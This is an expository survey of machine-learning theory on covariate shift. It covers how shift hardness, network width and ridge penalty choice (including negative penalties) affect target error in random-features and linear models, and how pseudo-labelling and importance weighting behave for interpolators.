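### When harder shifts raise the error

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that when the scales are equal, a harder shift never lowers the bias, and never lowers the total error if the label noise satisfies σ² ≤ ω.

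The infinite-width formula shows where the noise condition comes from. One can rewrite it as

c A_T + (1 − c) B_T,  with c = (σ² + B_S)/(γ_eff + B_S).

Both A_T and B_T weight the target variances by how much of the signal the fit missed. The fit misses most in the weak directions, so both averages rise or stay the same as the shift gets harder. If σ² is at most γ_eff, then c is at most 1 and neither average has a negative coefficient in the error, so a harder shift cannot lower the error. If σ² is larger, B_T has a negative coefficient and a harder shift can lower the error. In this limit, an explicit penalty helps satisfy σ² ≤ γ_eff because γ_eff includes the penalty.

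Tripuraneni and colleagues give a counterexample with large noise. They set α = 4, so a fifth of the directions have variance 4 and the others 0.25, and use a ReLU network with φ = 4, N = 16n and almost no explicit penalty. The theorem gives these values for the excess risk:

| Shift power θ | σ² = 0.25 | σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easier) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0.60 | 1.94 |
| −2 (harder) | 1.00 | 1.65 |

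With only one sample for every four dimensions, the network learns about half of the signal in the strong directions and 6% in the weak ones. The coefficients in the weak directions are therefore close to zero and contain little noise. As a result, noise adds less to the test error when the target distribution is concentrated in the weak directions than when it is concentrated in the strong ones. When σ² is 4, this reduction outweighs the increase in bias.

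The reversal is little cause for concern, because at σ² = 4 the network does worse on all three targets than predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. The condition σ² ≤ ω is far from necessary in this example. The errors on the easiest and hardest targets cross only at σ² ≈ 2.5, nearly seven times ω, where both are about 1.4.

The error from label noise alone explains why no simple ordering can hold for every model. One unit of target variance along a direction with source variance λ increases this error in proportion to λ/(λ + κ)², which peaks at λ = κ. This factor is about 1/λ when λ is far above κ and about λ/κ² when λ is far below it, matching the bounds of Mallinar and colleagues for major and minor directions. The exact formula also covers the directions in between, where a shift increases the error from noise the most.

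### Changes in overall scale

If the average input variance changes from s to s_T, the activation has a different best linear slope on the test inputs. Let ρ_T be the value of ρ at the new scale and ξ = √(ρ_T/ρ) the ratio of the slopes. The bias becomes

E[μ(1 − ξf)²],

so the average prediction recovers a fraction ξf of the signal instead of f. If ξ is below 1, the network underestimates even the directions it has learned fully. If ξ is above 1, it overestimates any direction with f > 1/ξ, and learning more of the signal then makes the bias worse. (The variance gains a factor ξ², and the value of ω at the new scale replaces the ω that appears next to A_T or B_T.)

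Tripuraneni and colleagues demonstrate this with the activation g(z) = z exp(−z²), which is steep near zero and flattens before turning down. If the average variance is 1 in training and 0.25 at test, ξ is about 2.8, because the smaller test inputs fall on the steep part of the activation. Along a fully learned direction, predictions are on average 2.8 times as large as they should be, and the squared error is 3.3 times that of predicting zero. In their calculations for this change of scale, the total error can rise as the network widens or as the shift becomes easier. With isotropic inputs and a training variance of 1, the error even falls as the test variance grows from 0.25 to 1, although larger inputs produce a larger signal and so leave more room for error.

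ReLU networks avoid this problem. Multiplying an input by a positive constant c multiplies every ReLU feature, and therefore the prediction, by c. The true signal grows by the same factor, so the squared error grows by a factor of c² and the error relative to the signal does not change. For ReLU, ξ is always 1, and the additional scale conditions in the general ordering theorem hold automatically.

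For other activations, Tripuraneni and colleagues defend the assumption of equal scales by noting that practitioners usually standardise inputs and that many networks contain normalisation layers. However, standardising does not always preserve covariate shift. If the labels depend on the original inputs, dividing the test inputs by their own standard deviation instead of the training one also changes the coefficients relating inputs to labels. The scales then match, but the trained coefficients are wrong for the rescaled test inputs.

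## Whether larger models lose less under a shift

In experiments with deep networks, larger models often lose less accuracy when the test inputs change. Tripuraneni and colleagues examine whether this also happens in the random-features model. They fix the training set and the input dimension, vary the number of hidden units N, and track the error on the source and the target.

### Width beyond the interpolation threshold

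With no penalty and N > n, the fraction of the signal that the network learns in each direction does not depend on N, because the width drops out of the equation for κ. More hidden units therefore only reduce the variance from the random first layer, and the formula from the previous section becomes

E_T(N) = E_T(∞) + C_T / (N/n − 1),  with C_T = (σ² + A_S)(ω + A_T)/(ω + A_S).

Here ω is the activation's built-in penalty, and A_S and A_T are averages of the unlearned fraction of the signal, weighted by the source and target variances.

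Tripuraneni and colleagues prove results about width that take a simple form if source and target inputs have the same average variance. The bias never rises with width, whatever the penalty. The variance never rises with width if the penalty is zero and N exceeds n. Under the same two conditions, the error on a harder target minus the error on an easier one also never rises with width.

The table applies the formula to the earlier ReLU network with φ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.1. The harder target (θ = −1) has most of its variance in the weak source directions.

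| N/n | Source error | Target error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 1.58 |
| Infinite | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.82 |

Whether the wider network loses less under a shift depends on whether the loss is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference between target and source error falls by more than half as the network widens, but the ratio of target to source error rises from 1.32 to 1.82. A difference of 0.09 remains at any width because it comes from what the network learned from a limited sample.

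The benefit of width can disappear if the penalty is not zero. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the penalty that minimised the source error at each width, the error on hard targets rose with width over part of the range. The mismatch in average variance described earlier can also remove the benefit.

### Wide networks in the benign regime

In *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) study ReLU random features under the benign overfitting conditions rather than in the proportional regime. The input dimension d is far larger than the number of samples n (n is at most d^(1/4)), and the network has at least d hidden units. Each test input is x + δ, where the shift δ is independent of x and a constant t limits its strength. They measure the worst error over all permitted shifts.

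The source excess risk goes to zero, but the worst target excess risk stays above a constant multiple of

σ²t × (d/N + share of the source variance in the minor directions).

Widening the network reduces only the d/N term in the lower bound. In both of the paper's example spectra, the minor directions hold almost all the variance, so this bound only halves as the network grows from N = d to infinite width. The upper bound also contains terms that do not shrink with width, including one that depends on how steeply the true function varies with the input.

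The linear theory suggests that the remaining error comes from the minor directions. If the target raises the variance of every minor direction to about t/n times the total source variance, the linear noise formula gives σ²t times the minor share. But Hao and colleagues limit the shift in these directions to t times the largest minor variance, so the shift can reach that size only if the largest minor variance is about 1/n of the total. This holds in their power-law example. In their other example, the minor variances are far smaller, so the permitted shifts mostly just rescale the inputs, and the target error given by the linear formula also vanishes. The constant lower bound therefore appears to need an extra condition on the spectrum.

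Hao and colleagues also show that averaging several networks with independent first layers reduces the target error. The guaranteed improvement from K networks is proportional to 1 − 1/K and to d/N, so it becomes negligible when each network is very wide. This fits the random-features formula, in which extra width removes only the variance from the first layer, which averaging also removes.

In the paper's simulations, the target error fell with both width and averaging. But these simulations do not test the theorem's noise terms, because the label noise had a variance of only 0.000025. They also used 40 samples in 40 dimensions, far from the regime the theorem assumes.

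### A straight line between source and target error

In the random-features model, the source error also falls like 1/(N/n − 1), with σ² + A_S in place of C_T. Eliminating N gives

E_T − E_T(∞) = slope × (E_S − E_S(∞)),  with slope = (ω + A_T)/(ω + A_S).

As the width varies, the source and target errors therefore lie exactly on a straight line. A harder shift moves test variance toward directions that the network has learned less well, which makes A_T larger than A_S and the slope greater than one. In the example, the slope is 1.23 for the harder target and 0.91 for an easier target that favours the strong directions (θ = 2). The slope is never negative, even if the target is neither harder nor easier than the source. So among interpolating networks that differ only in width, the one with the lowest source error also has the lowest target error. A small ridge penalty bends the line only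 slightly.

Tripuraneni and colleagues connect this result with experiments on image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for the benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, but their ranking barely changed. Accuracy on the new test sets was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original ones, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19).

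Rewritten for error rates in percent, the two fitted lines are

new error = 1.69 × old error + 3.7 on CIFAR-10, and
new error = 1.11 × old error + 9.2 on ImageNet.

Both intercepts are positive, as in the random-features example. Better models therefore lose fewer percentage points, but their error rate grows by a larger factor. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8. The error of a random-features model with 256,000 features rose by more than 12 points, from 14.4% to 26.9%, but only by a factor of 1.9.

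The theory also predicts slopes below one for easy shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues found such a slope on a set of ImageNet pictures that human annotators labelled consistently, and a slope above one on greyscale pictures. The match is only qualitative, because the theoretical line describes the squared error of one kind of network at different widths, whereas the experiments compare the accuracy of many different architectures.

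In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how common such lines are. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. A line explained at least 98% of the variation in target accuracy for several reproduced benchmarks and for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training samples moved it along the line for its dataset. Larger models thus did better on the target when they did better on the source, but size made no visible difference to target accuracy among models with the same source accuracy.

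### When source error does not determine target error

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, ask when the source error alone determines the target error, even if the training loss, penalty, sample size and label noise all vary. They use Gaussian inputs in the proportional regime. In the simplest version of their result, the source has equal variance in every direction in which it varies at all. Within those directions, the fitted coefficients behave like

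a × (true coefficients) + c × (random noise),

where the training method and data determine a and c.

The squared error on the source is a sum of (1 − a)² and c² with fixed weights. On the target, the weight on (1 − a)² depends on the target variance in the directions that carry signal, while the weight on c² depends on the average target variance over all the source directions. The source and target errors are monotonically related only if the shift changes both weights by the same factor, and the relation is then linear.

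For example, suppose the target doubles the variance where the signal lies but leaves the overall average variance unchanged. A model whose error comes entirely from shrinkage then has twice the error on the target, while one whose error comes entirely from noise has the same error as before. The two models can have identical source errors, so no single line relating source error to target error can fit both. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume an isotropic signal, which has no preferred direction, so this case cannot arise in their setting.

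The condition is weaker for classification. A linear classifier's error rate depends on the direction of its coefficient vector, not its length, so only the ratio c/a matters. LeJeune and colleagues prove that the source and target error rates are then monotonically related, even if the shift favours the signal directions. If the target also has no variance in directions absent from the source, the relation is linear on a scale very close to the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used. The relation does not carry over to the logistic and hinge losses commonly used to train classifiers. Ranking models by one of those losses on a validation set can therefore give a different order from the one on the target, even where ranking by error rate would give the correct order.

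Miller and colleagues found that a covariance shift can weaken the linear relation between source and target accuracy on real images. A linear fit explained only 44% of the variation in target accuracy when they added Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

One would expect this from the linear theory. Noise with the same covariance as the inputs multiplies the variance in every direction by the same factor, so the relative weights on the coefficient errors stay the same. Noise with equal variance in every direction causes the largest proportional increase in the directions where the source varies least. Errors in those directions barely affect source accuracy, so two models can be equally accurate on the source and differ widely in accuracy on the noisy images.

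### Where the trend bends or reverses

The random-features model gives a straight line only when N > n. With fewer features than samples, the fraction of the signal that the model learns changes with the width, and the relation is curved. In the running example, a network with almost no features predicts nearly zero and has an error of about 1 on both distributions. At N = 0.25n, the source error has fallen to 0.82, but the error on the harder target has risen to 1.14. Adding features to a very small network can therefore lower its source error and raise its target error, even under pure covariate shift with an isotropic signal.

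Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report cases in real data where models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. One of their datasets is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues had already found no clear linear relationship between source and target accuracy on this dataset. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks, retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, and tested the result after each of ten epochs. Within nearly every network, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The pattern became much clearer when they trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that forces the classifiers to rely on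 different features.

When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers from the tenth epoch, the reversal disappeared from the plot. Comparing only fully trained models can therefore hide it. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

These reversals are weaker evidence about model size because the classifiers differed in training time and random seed but not in size. Teney and colleagues attribute the reversals to features that predict the right label on the source data and the wrong one on the target data, such as image backgrounds that swap between classes. The relation between input and label then changes too, so the shift is not only a covariate shift.

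Sanyal and colleagues connect the reversal with fitting noisy labels. They trained three-layer networks to fit every label in a set of handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, and moved in opposite directions when many were. In the satellite experiment described earlier, the relation stayed positive among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels. These included narrower networks as well as ones with early stopping or stronger regularisation. Extra capacity can therefore do harm by letting a network fit noise that a smaller one would not.

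Their theorem for linear classifiers concerns covariate shift, unlike the image experiments, because the shift changes only features that are irrelevant to the label. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the shift changes the predicted class of a correctly classified input. This bound approaches one as the number of irrelevant features with substantial weights grows, if the shift pushes against those weights and the inputs lie close enough to the decision boundary.

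### What "larger" means

Some of these results seem to conflict because "larger" refers to different quantities. In Tripuraneni et al. and Hao et al., a larger model has more random features computed from the same inputs. The extra features average out the randomness of the first layer without adding input directions in which the target could vary.

A model can also become larger because its inputs have more dimensions. In the random-features example, increasing d from 0.5n to 2n at infinite width raises the source error from 0.11 to 0.51 and the difference between target and source error from 0.09 to 0.19. The signal in this model is spread over all directions, so each new dimension adds another coefficient that the network must learn from the same number of samples.

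Mallinar and colleagues measure model size by the effective rank R_k of the source's minor directions. In their setting, the signal can lie in a few major directions, so additional minor directions need not contain anything to learn. These extra directions spread the fitted noise more thinly. This protects against shifts that multiply the existing variances but, as shown earlier, not against shifts that add a fixed amount of variance in every direction.

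The favourable results on width do not cover the earlier example with a million weak directions. They assume an isotropic signal and bounded input variances, which prevent a few strong directions from carrying most of the signal.

A small difference between source and target error does not necessarily mean a good model, even where width narrows that difference. In the table's example, always predicting zero gives an error of 1 on both distributions, so the difference is zero. The network with N = 5n has a larger difference, 0.11, but a lower target error, 0.29.

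## Choosing the ridge penalty for a shifted test distribution

The results on width mostly set the ridge penalty to zero, so that a wide enough network fits its training labels exactly. In practice the penalty can be tuned, and a shift in the inputs can change its best value. A positive penalty has lower target error than exact fitting when most of the error comes from fitted noise. When most of the error comes from the fit shrinking the signal, the best penalty can be negative.

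### Penalties below zero

Ridge regression multiplies the coefficients of the unpenalized fit by s/(s + τ) along the direction matching each eigenvalue s of XXᵀ/n. A positive τ shrinks the coefficients, and a negative τ enlarges them. A model with a negative penalty doesn't interpolate, because its predictions on the training inputs overshoot the labels. It can still predict better than the minimum-norm interpolator, whose built-in penalty shrinks the signal, because a negative τ cancels part of that shrinkage.

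When d exceeds n, the training error plus a negative penalty has no minimum, because coefficients orthogonal to the training inputs can grow without affecting the fit. But the formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nτI)⁻¹y still gives a unique answer if τ is greater than minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. As τ falls to that limit, the multiplier s/(s + τ) for the smallest eigenvalue s grows to infinity.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, give this lower limit for the proportional regime. One first finds the number κ_min, larger than minus the smallest input variance, that solves

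1 = φ × average of λ_i²/(λ_i + κ_min)²,

where the λ_i are the source variances. The limit is then

τ_min = κ_min − φ × average of κ_min λ_i/(λ_i + κ_min).

The definition in the paper's main text omits the factor κ_min from the last average, but the appendix includes it. If the training inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the lower limit on the penalty is −(√φ − 1)², which is −0.17 at φ = 2 and −4.7 at φ = 10. Earlier work used a more conservative limit, this expression multiplied by the smallest input variance. In one of the paper's examples without shift, at φ = 10, the best penalty is below that conservative limit.

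### The target error at any penalty

Patil and colleagues derive the limiting target error of ridge regression for any permitted penalty and any target covariance. They assume that the training inputs, once rotated and rescaled, have independent coordinates with bounded moments of order slightly above four, and that all input variances lie between fixed positive constants. The inputs need not be Gaussian.

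As in the random-features formulas, the fit learns a fraction f_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of the signal along source axis i. Here κ solves

κ = τ + κ(f_1 + … + f_d)/n.

Let m be the missed signal, with entries (1 − f_i)β_i along the source axes. Under covariate shift, the excess risk tends to

mᵀΣ_T m + v(σ² + mᵀΣ_S m),

where v = [Σ_i μ_iλ_i/(λ_i + κ)²] / [n − Σ_i f_i²] and μ_i is the target variance along source axis i.

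The first term is the missed signal, weighted by the full target covariance, so it also covers rotated targets. The factor v is the target error that each unit of label noise causes. It also multiplies mᵀΣ_S m because missed signal acts like additional label noise.

Raising τ raises κ, which increases the missed signal and lowers v. For one important class of signals, the best penalty does not depend on the target covariance, even though the target covariance affects both sides of this trade-off.

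### Signals with no preferred direction

If the signal is isotropic, the best penalty is

τ = φσ²/‖β‖²,

whatever the target covariance. With the signal-to-noise ratio SNR = ‖β‖²/σ², this is φ/SNR.

The reason is visible in a single direction. Let u be an eigenvector of XᵀX/n with eigenvalue s. Averaged over the signal and the noise, the squared coefficient error along u is

(τ²‖β‖²/d + σ²s/n) / (s + τ)².

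This error is smallest at τ = dσ²/(n‖β‖²) = φ/SNR for every positive s, and does not depend on τ if s is zero. Errors along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated on average, so the target covariance only sets the weight on each direction. Since the same τ minimizes the error in every direction, changing the weights does not change the best τ. This holds at any finite sample size.

Patil and colleagues point out that cross-validation on source data therefore finds the right penalty for every target, without any information about the shift.

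Tripuraneni and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random features at infinite width, when source and target inputs have the same average variance. The best explicit penalty is

γ = ρ(σ² − ω),

where ω is the activation's built-in penalty and ρ the squared slope of its linear part. This is the same rule as in the linear model, because it makes the effective penalty γ/ρ + ω equal to σ², or τ = φσ² in the linear convention, where this model's signal has length 1. Exact fitting is best only if σ² happens to equal ω. With more noise than that, the network needs a positive penalty, and with less noise it needs a negative one.

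For the earlier ReLU network with φ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.1, ω is 0.36 and the best penalty is about −0.07. This penalty lowers the source error from 0.109 to 0.079 and the error on the harder target (θ = −1) from 0.198 to 0.140. The total regularization stays positive because the negative penalty removes only the excess part of the built-in regularization.

With the best penalty, harder shifts give higher errors at any noise level, as Tripuraneni and colleagues prove. In the earlier example with noise variance 4, the unpenalized network had lower errors on harder targets. With the best penalty at infinite width, the error is 0.83 on the easier target, 0.86 without a shift and 0.99 on the harder target, and the network no longer does worse than predicting zero.

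### Signals that favor some directions

Benign overfitting in the linear model requires the signal to lie mostly in a few strong directions, so the isotropic result does not cover this case. For a fixed coefficient vector, the best penalty can depend on the target distribution, and Patil and colleagues determine the sign of the best penalty in three cases.

If d is smaller than n, the best penalty under covariate shift is never negative. The unpenalized fit has no bias, so a negative penalty cannot reduce it. Raising τ slightly above zero lowers the variance to first order, while the bias grows only with the square of κ, so the best penalty is strictly positive whenever there is label noise.

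The best penalty is also never negative if d exceeds n and the target has variance 1 in every direction. The error on this target is the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true coefficients β. Every ridge fit lies in the span of the training inputs, and without noise the minimum-norm interpolator is the point in that span closest to β, so no nonzero penalty can improve on it. With noise, a positive penalty is better.

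The best ridge penalty can be negative when d exceeds n and the test inputs vary more along the signal than in other directions. To isolate the effect of the shift, Patil and colleagues use training inputs with variance 1 in every direction, because a negative penalty is never best for such inputs without a shift.

The fit then learns the same fraction f = 1/(1 + κ) of the signal in every direction. Writing t for the average target variance, the error formula becomes

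(1 − f)² βᵀΣ_Tβ + t · φf²/(1 − φf²) · (σ² + (1 − f)²‖β‖²).

At zero penalty f is 1/φ, and lowering the penalty raises f. Differentiating at f = 1/φ shows that a small increase in f changes the error at the rate

−2 · (φ − 1)/φ · (βᵀΣ_Tβ − t‖β‖²) + 2tσ² (φ/(φ − 1))².

A negative penalty therefore beats exact fitting if

βᵀΣ_Tβ > t (‖β‖² + (φ/(φ − 1))³ σ²).

If the left side is smaller, some positive penalty beats exact fitting. Exact fitting is optimal only when the two sides are equal.

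The condition as printed in the paper divides both signal terms by d but not the noise term. The printed condition would be nearly impossible to satisfy at d = 500 with realistic noise, and it does not agree with the paper's own risk formula. The version above is supported by one of the paper's examples, which has φ = 1.5, σ² = 0.01, t = 1, ‖β‖² = 0.5 and βᵀΣ_Tβ ≈ 0.83. The right side is 0.5 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.77, so the condition holds, and the plotted error is lowest at a negative penalty.

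For another example, let φ = 2 and t = 1, and let the target have variance 4 along the signal. The condition becomes 4‖β‖² > ‖β‖² + 8σ², so a negative penalty is best when ‖β‖²/σ² exceeds 8/3. The table gives values of the error formula for ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.1.

| Penalty τ | Signal learned | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (best on source) | 43% | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 1.35 |
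| −0.1 (best on target) | 56% | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| −0.16 | 65% | 1.26 | 1.64 |

Predicting zero would give an error of 1 on the source and 4 on the target. Most of the improvement over the source-tuned model comes from reducing the penalty to zero, and the negative penalty adds only another 6%. Making the penalty much more negative is risky because the error becomes infinite at the lower limit of −0.17.

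The noise term in the condition contains the factor (φ/(φ − 1))³, which rises from 1.4 at φ = 10 to 8 at φ = 2 and 1,331 at φ = 1.1. Even a little noise therefore makes a positive penalty best near the double-descent peak.

### Opposite corrections for opposite shifts

The condition matches the earlier distinction between concentrated and spread shifts. A shift concentrated along the signal barely changes the average variance t but raises βᵀΣ_Tβ, which increases the test error from shrinkage and favors a smaller penalty. A shift spread over many directions raises t, which increases the test error from fitted noise and favors a larger penalty.

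The example with a million weak directions shows how badly source tuning can fail for a spread shift. Suppose the ten major directions carry a signal of squared length 1 and the noise variance is lowered to 0.01. The figures below use the error formula only as an approximation, because its proof doesn't cover directions this weak.

The penalty that minimizes source error is about −0.004, which cancels almost half of the built-in penalty of 0.01 and lowers the source error from about 0.00021 to 0.00016. On the target with variance 1 in every direction, the same change raises the error from about 1 to about 3.2, because a smaller total penalty enlarges the fitted noise. The best penalty for that target is about 0.1, which gives an error of about 0.03. Tuning on the source therefore selects a penalty with the wrong sign here, and the resulting target error is about a hundred times the lowest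 ridge regression can achieve.

Ridge regression can be a poor method for such targets even with the right penalty. In the earlier construction by Tang and colleagues, it cannot converge faster than 1/√n, even when the penalty can depend on the target.

### When the relation between input and label changes

Patil and colleagues also find negative optimal penalties with fewer dimensions than samples, but these come from a change in the coefficients, not from covariate shift. In their example, the target's coefficients are twice the source's, φ is 0.5 and the noise is low. Unpenalized regression learns the source coefficients without bias, so its predictions on the target are on average half as large as they should be. A negative penalty enlarges the coefficients, which happens to correct part of this error. Their theorem for this case requires the noise variance to go to zero, and gives a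 more general condition for noisy data.

This distinction matters for an experiment with MNIST's handwritten digits. Patil and colleagues turned each image into 1,000 random features and used ridge regression to predict the digit's numerical value from only 64 training images. They then removed some digits from the test set and recorded the penalty with the lowest error, averaged over 100 training samples.

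| Digits removed from the test set | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 |

The positive sign of the table's last entry is correct, even though the caption describes the best penalty as growing more negative with the shift. According to the paper's appendix, the optimum becomes positive again, probably because removing the digit 1 weakens the alignment between signal and target covariance.

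The experiment shows that the best penalty can change a lot and pass through zero, but it is weak evidence for the covariate-shift theorem. A digit's value is not a linear function of the features, so removing digits also changes the best linear coefficients. It also changes the average label, from about 4.5 with all ten digits to about 5.8 with the last four removals, if the digits are equally common. The paper links the trend to its covariate-shift theorem in one place and to its theorem on changed coefficients in another.

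### More data helps if the penalty is right

In the example with a million weak directions and σ² = 1, doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 samples doubles the interpolator's error on the isotropic target. With the best ridge penalty for that target at each sample size, the error instead falls from about 0.15 to about 0.11.

Patil and colleagues prove that if one chooses the ridge penalty that minimizes the target error, that error never falls as φ = d/n rises with the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. More samples per dimension therefore never increase this error, and the double-descent peak disappears. The result holds for any target covariance, even if the coefficients also change.

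The proof compares a single ridge fit to all n samples with the average of the coefficients from ridge fits to many random subsamples of a fixed size. In the proportional limit, this average has the same target error as a single fit to all the data with a larger penalty. For a given subsample size, a larger full sample cannot worsen the average, and it also allows larger subsamples. The best average therefore never gets worse with more data, and neither does the best ridge fit.

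The same equivalence shows that averaging interpolators over subsamples always acts like a positive ridge penalty, so it cannot replace a negative penalty when one is optimal.

A fixed penalty doesn't give the same guarantee. With isotropic inputs and no shift, the variance at a fixed τ > 0 rises with φ until φ = 1 + τ, then falls. (The paper's theorem states this for the bias, but its proof derives it for the variance.) When φ is above 1 + τ and there is enough noise, collecting more data without adjusting the penalty can therefore increase the error.

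### Tuning on the source at finite width

Choosing the penalty to minimize source error can also bring back a peak in the target error. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared tuning on the source with tuning on the target for ReLU random features with φ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, allowing only nonnegative penalties. When they minimized the target error at each width, it never rose as the network widened. The target error on hard shifts still had a peak when they minimized the source error instead. This peak was not at N = n, where the error of unpenalized networks peaks, so it may have a different cause.

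The optimal penalties for the source and the target differed most when the network had fewer hidden units than samples (N < n), where hard targets needed a much larger penalty than the source. Above N = n, the two penalties were close, and they coincided near N = 2n for every shift in the family. Tripuraneni and colleagues have no explanation for this. The penalties also approach each other as N goes to infinity, as follows from the formula ρ(σ² − ω).

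An isotropic signal makes it safe to tune the ridge penalty on source data in linear regression and in infinitely wide networks, but not in narrow ones. A narrow network can represent only part of the linear signal, so the ridge fit no longer treats all signal directions equally.

### Tuning without target labels

Patil and colleagues study the best possible penalty and leave open how to find it from data. With labelled target examples, one can choose the penalty by validating on them. Unlabelled target inputs are often much easier to get, and one can estimate the target covariance Σ_T from them. But the condition for a negative penalty also involves βᵀΣ_Tβ, and without target labels, one can only estimate β from the source labels.

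Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, combine the two kinds of data. Their method covers ridge-penalized linear, logistic and Poisson regression, including kernel versions that can fit nonlinear relations. It has four steps:

1. Split the labelled source data into two parts, typically halves.
2. Train a candidate model on one part for each penalty in a grid, and train a separate "imputation" model on the other part with a very small penalty.
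3. Use the imputation model to predict a label for every unlabelled target input.
4. Choose the candidate that agrees best with these pseudo-labels on the target inputs.

One might expect the pseudo-labels to need as much accuracy as possible, but they mainly need low bias. For squared error, a candidate's average disagreement with the pseudo-labels equals

candidate's error + imputation model's error − 2 × the average product of the two models' errors.

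The imputation model's own squared error is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The product of its error and a candidate's error averages to zero, apart from the contribution of the imputation model's bias, because its noise comes from different training samples and is independent of the candidates. But if shrinkage biases the pseudo-labels, candidates with the same shrinkage look better than they are. Weill and Wang therefore recommend an imputation penalty of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and in practice use the smallest penalty in the grid. In their experiments, the result barely depended on the exact value in this low range.

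For logistic regression, the pseudo-labels must be probabilities. Rounding them to 0 or 1 would reward candidates for being overconfident.

Weill and Wang prove error bounds that adapt to an unknown shift. The bounds depend on an effective sample size, which measures how informative the source labels are about the target. On synthetic and real data, the method did better than both tuning on the source and weighting the source examples to resemble the target.

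These guarantees assume pure covariate shift, a correctly specified model and target inputs from within the range of the source inputs. The method cannot select a negative penalty because its grid contains only positive ones. This doesn't matter for the isotropic target in the example with a million weak directions, where the best penalty is positive. But the imputation model in that example is trained on only 500 of the 1,000 source samples and nearly interpolates them, so its target error could be as high as about 50σ². The ranking would be reliable only with enough unlabelled inputs to average out errors of that size.

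## What reweighting the training data does to an interpolating model

Besides tuning a penalty, one can use unlabelled target inputs to change the training loss itself. Importance weighting, the classical correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each training sample by the density ratio

w(x) = (target density at x) / (source density at x).

The source density then cancels, so the average weighted loss over the source equals the average unweighted loss over the target. According to *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), Shimodaira (2000) was the first to prove that maximum likelihood with these weights is consistent.

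### Where weights help, and what they cost

Weights help when a model is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere. Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that such a model must make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. Suppose y = x² without noise, the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1. The best straight line on the source is x − 1/6, which has a mean squared error of 1/180 on the target. Weighting by the density ratio gives the line 1.5x − 0.54 in large samples, and its error on the target is 16 times smaller.

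If the model can represent the true relation, no such compromise is needed. Tang and colleagues cite Shimodaira's result that, in this case, no weighted version of maximum likelihood asymptotically outperforms the unweighted one.

Weights also add variance, because a few samples can dominate the fit. For Gaussian inputs, raising the variance by 10% in each of 1,000 directions makes the average squared weight about 150, so a weighted average is roughly as noisy as an unweighted average of 1/150 as many samples. If the variance in any direction at least doubles, the average squared weight is infinite. A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance.

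### Why the weights drop out

An interpolator has zero error on every training sample, so reweighting the samples leaves its training loss at zero. Many interpolators fit the same data, and a further short proof determines which one training reaches.

Let W be the diagonal matrix of positive weights w_i, and run gradient descent from zero on the weighted squared loss. With step size η, each step is

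b ← b + (η/n) XᵀW(y − Xb).

Multiplying the weighted gradient descent update by X shows that each step multiplies the residual y − Xb by I − (η/n)XXᵀW. The matrix XXᵀW has the same eigenvalues as W^(1/2)XXᵀW^(1/2), which are all positive if the training inputs are linearly independent, so the residual shrinks to zero for a small enough η. As in unweighted gradient descent, b stays in the span of the training inputs. The only exact fit in that span is the minimum-norm interpolator, so training reaches it whatever the weights.

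In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extend this argument to weights that change during training, as long as each one settles at a positive value. This covers many versions of distributionally robust optimisation, which keeps raising the weights of the samples or groups with the highest loss. For wide neural networks trained with squared loss, they prove that the weighted and unweighted predictions differ by at most order (width)^(−1/4). They also trained a 784-dimensional linear model on six handwritten digits (five zeros and a one). Unweighted training, importance weighting and a robust method all converged to the same coefficients.

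The target error bounds of Mallinar and colleagues therefore apply unchanged to a weighted interpolator. In the running example with a million weak directions, the excess risk due to noise stays at about 100σ² on the isotropic target for any positive weights. A weight of zero is different because it removes the sample.

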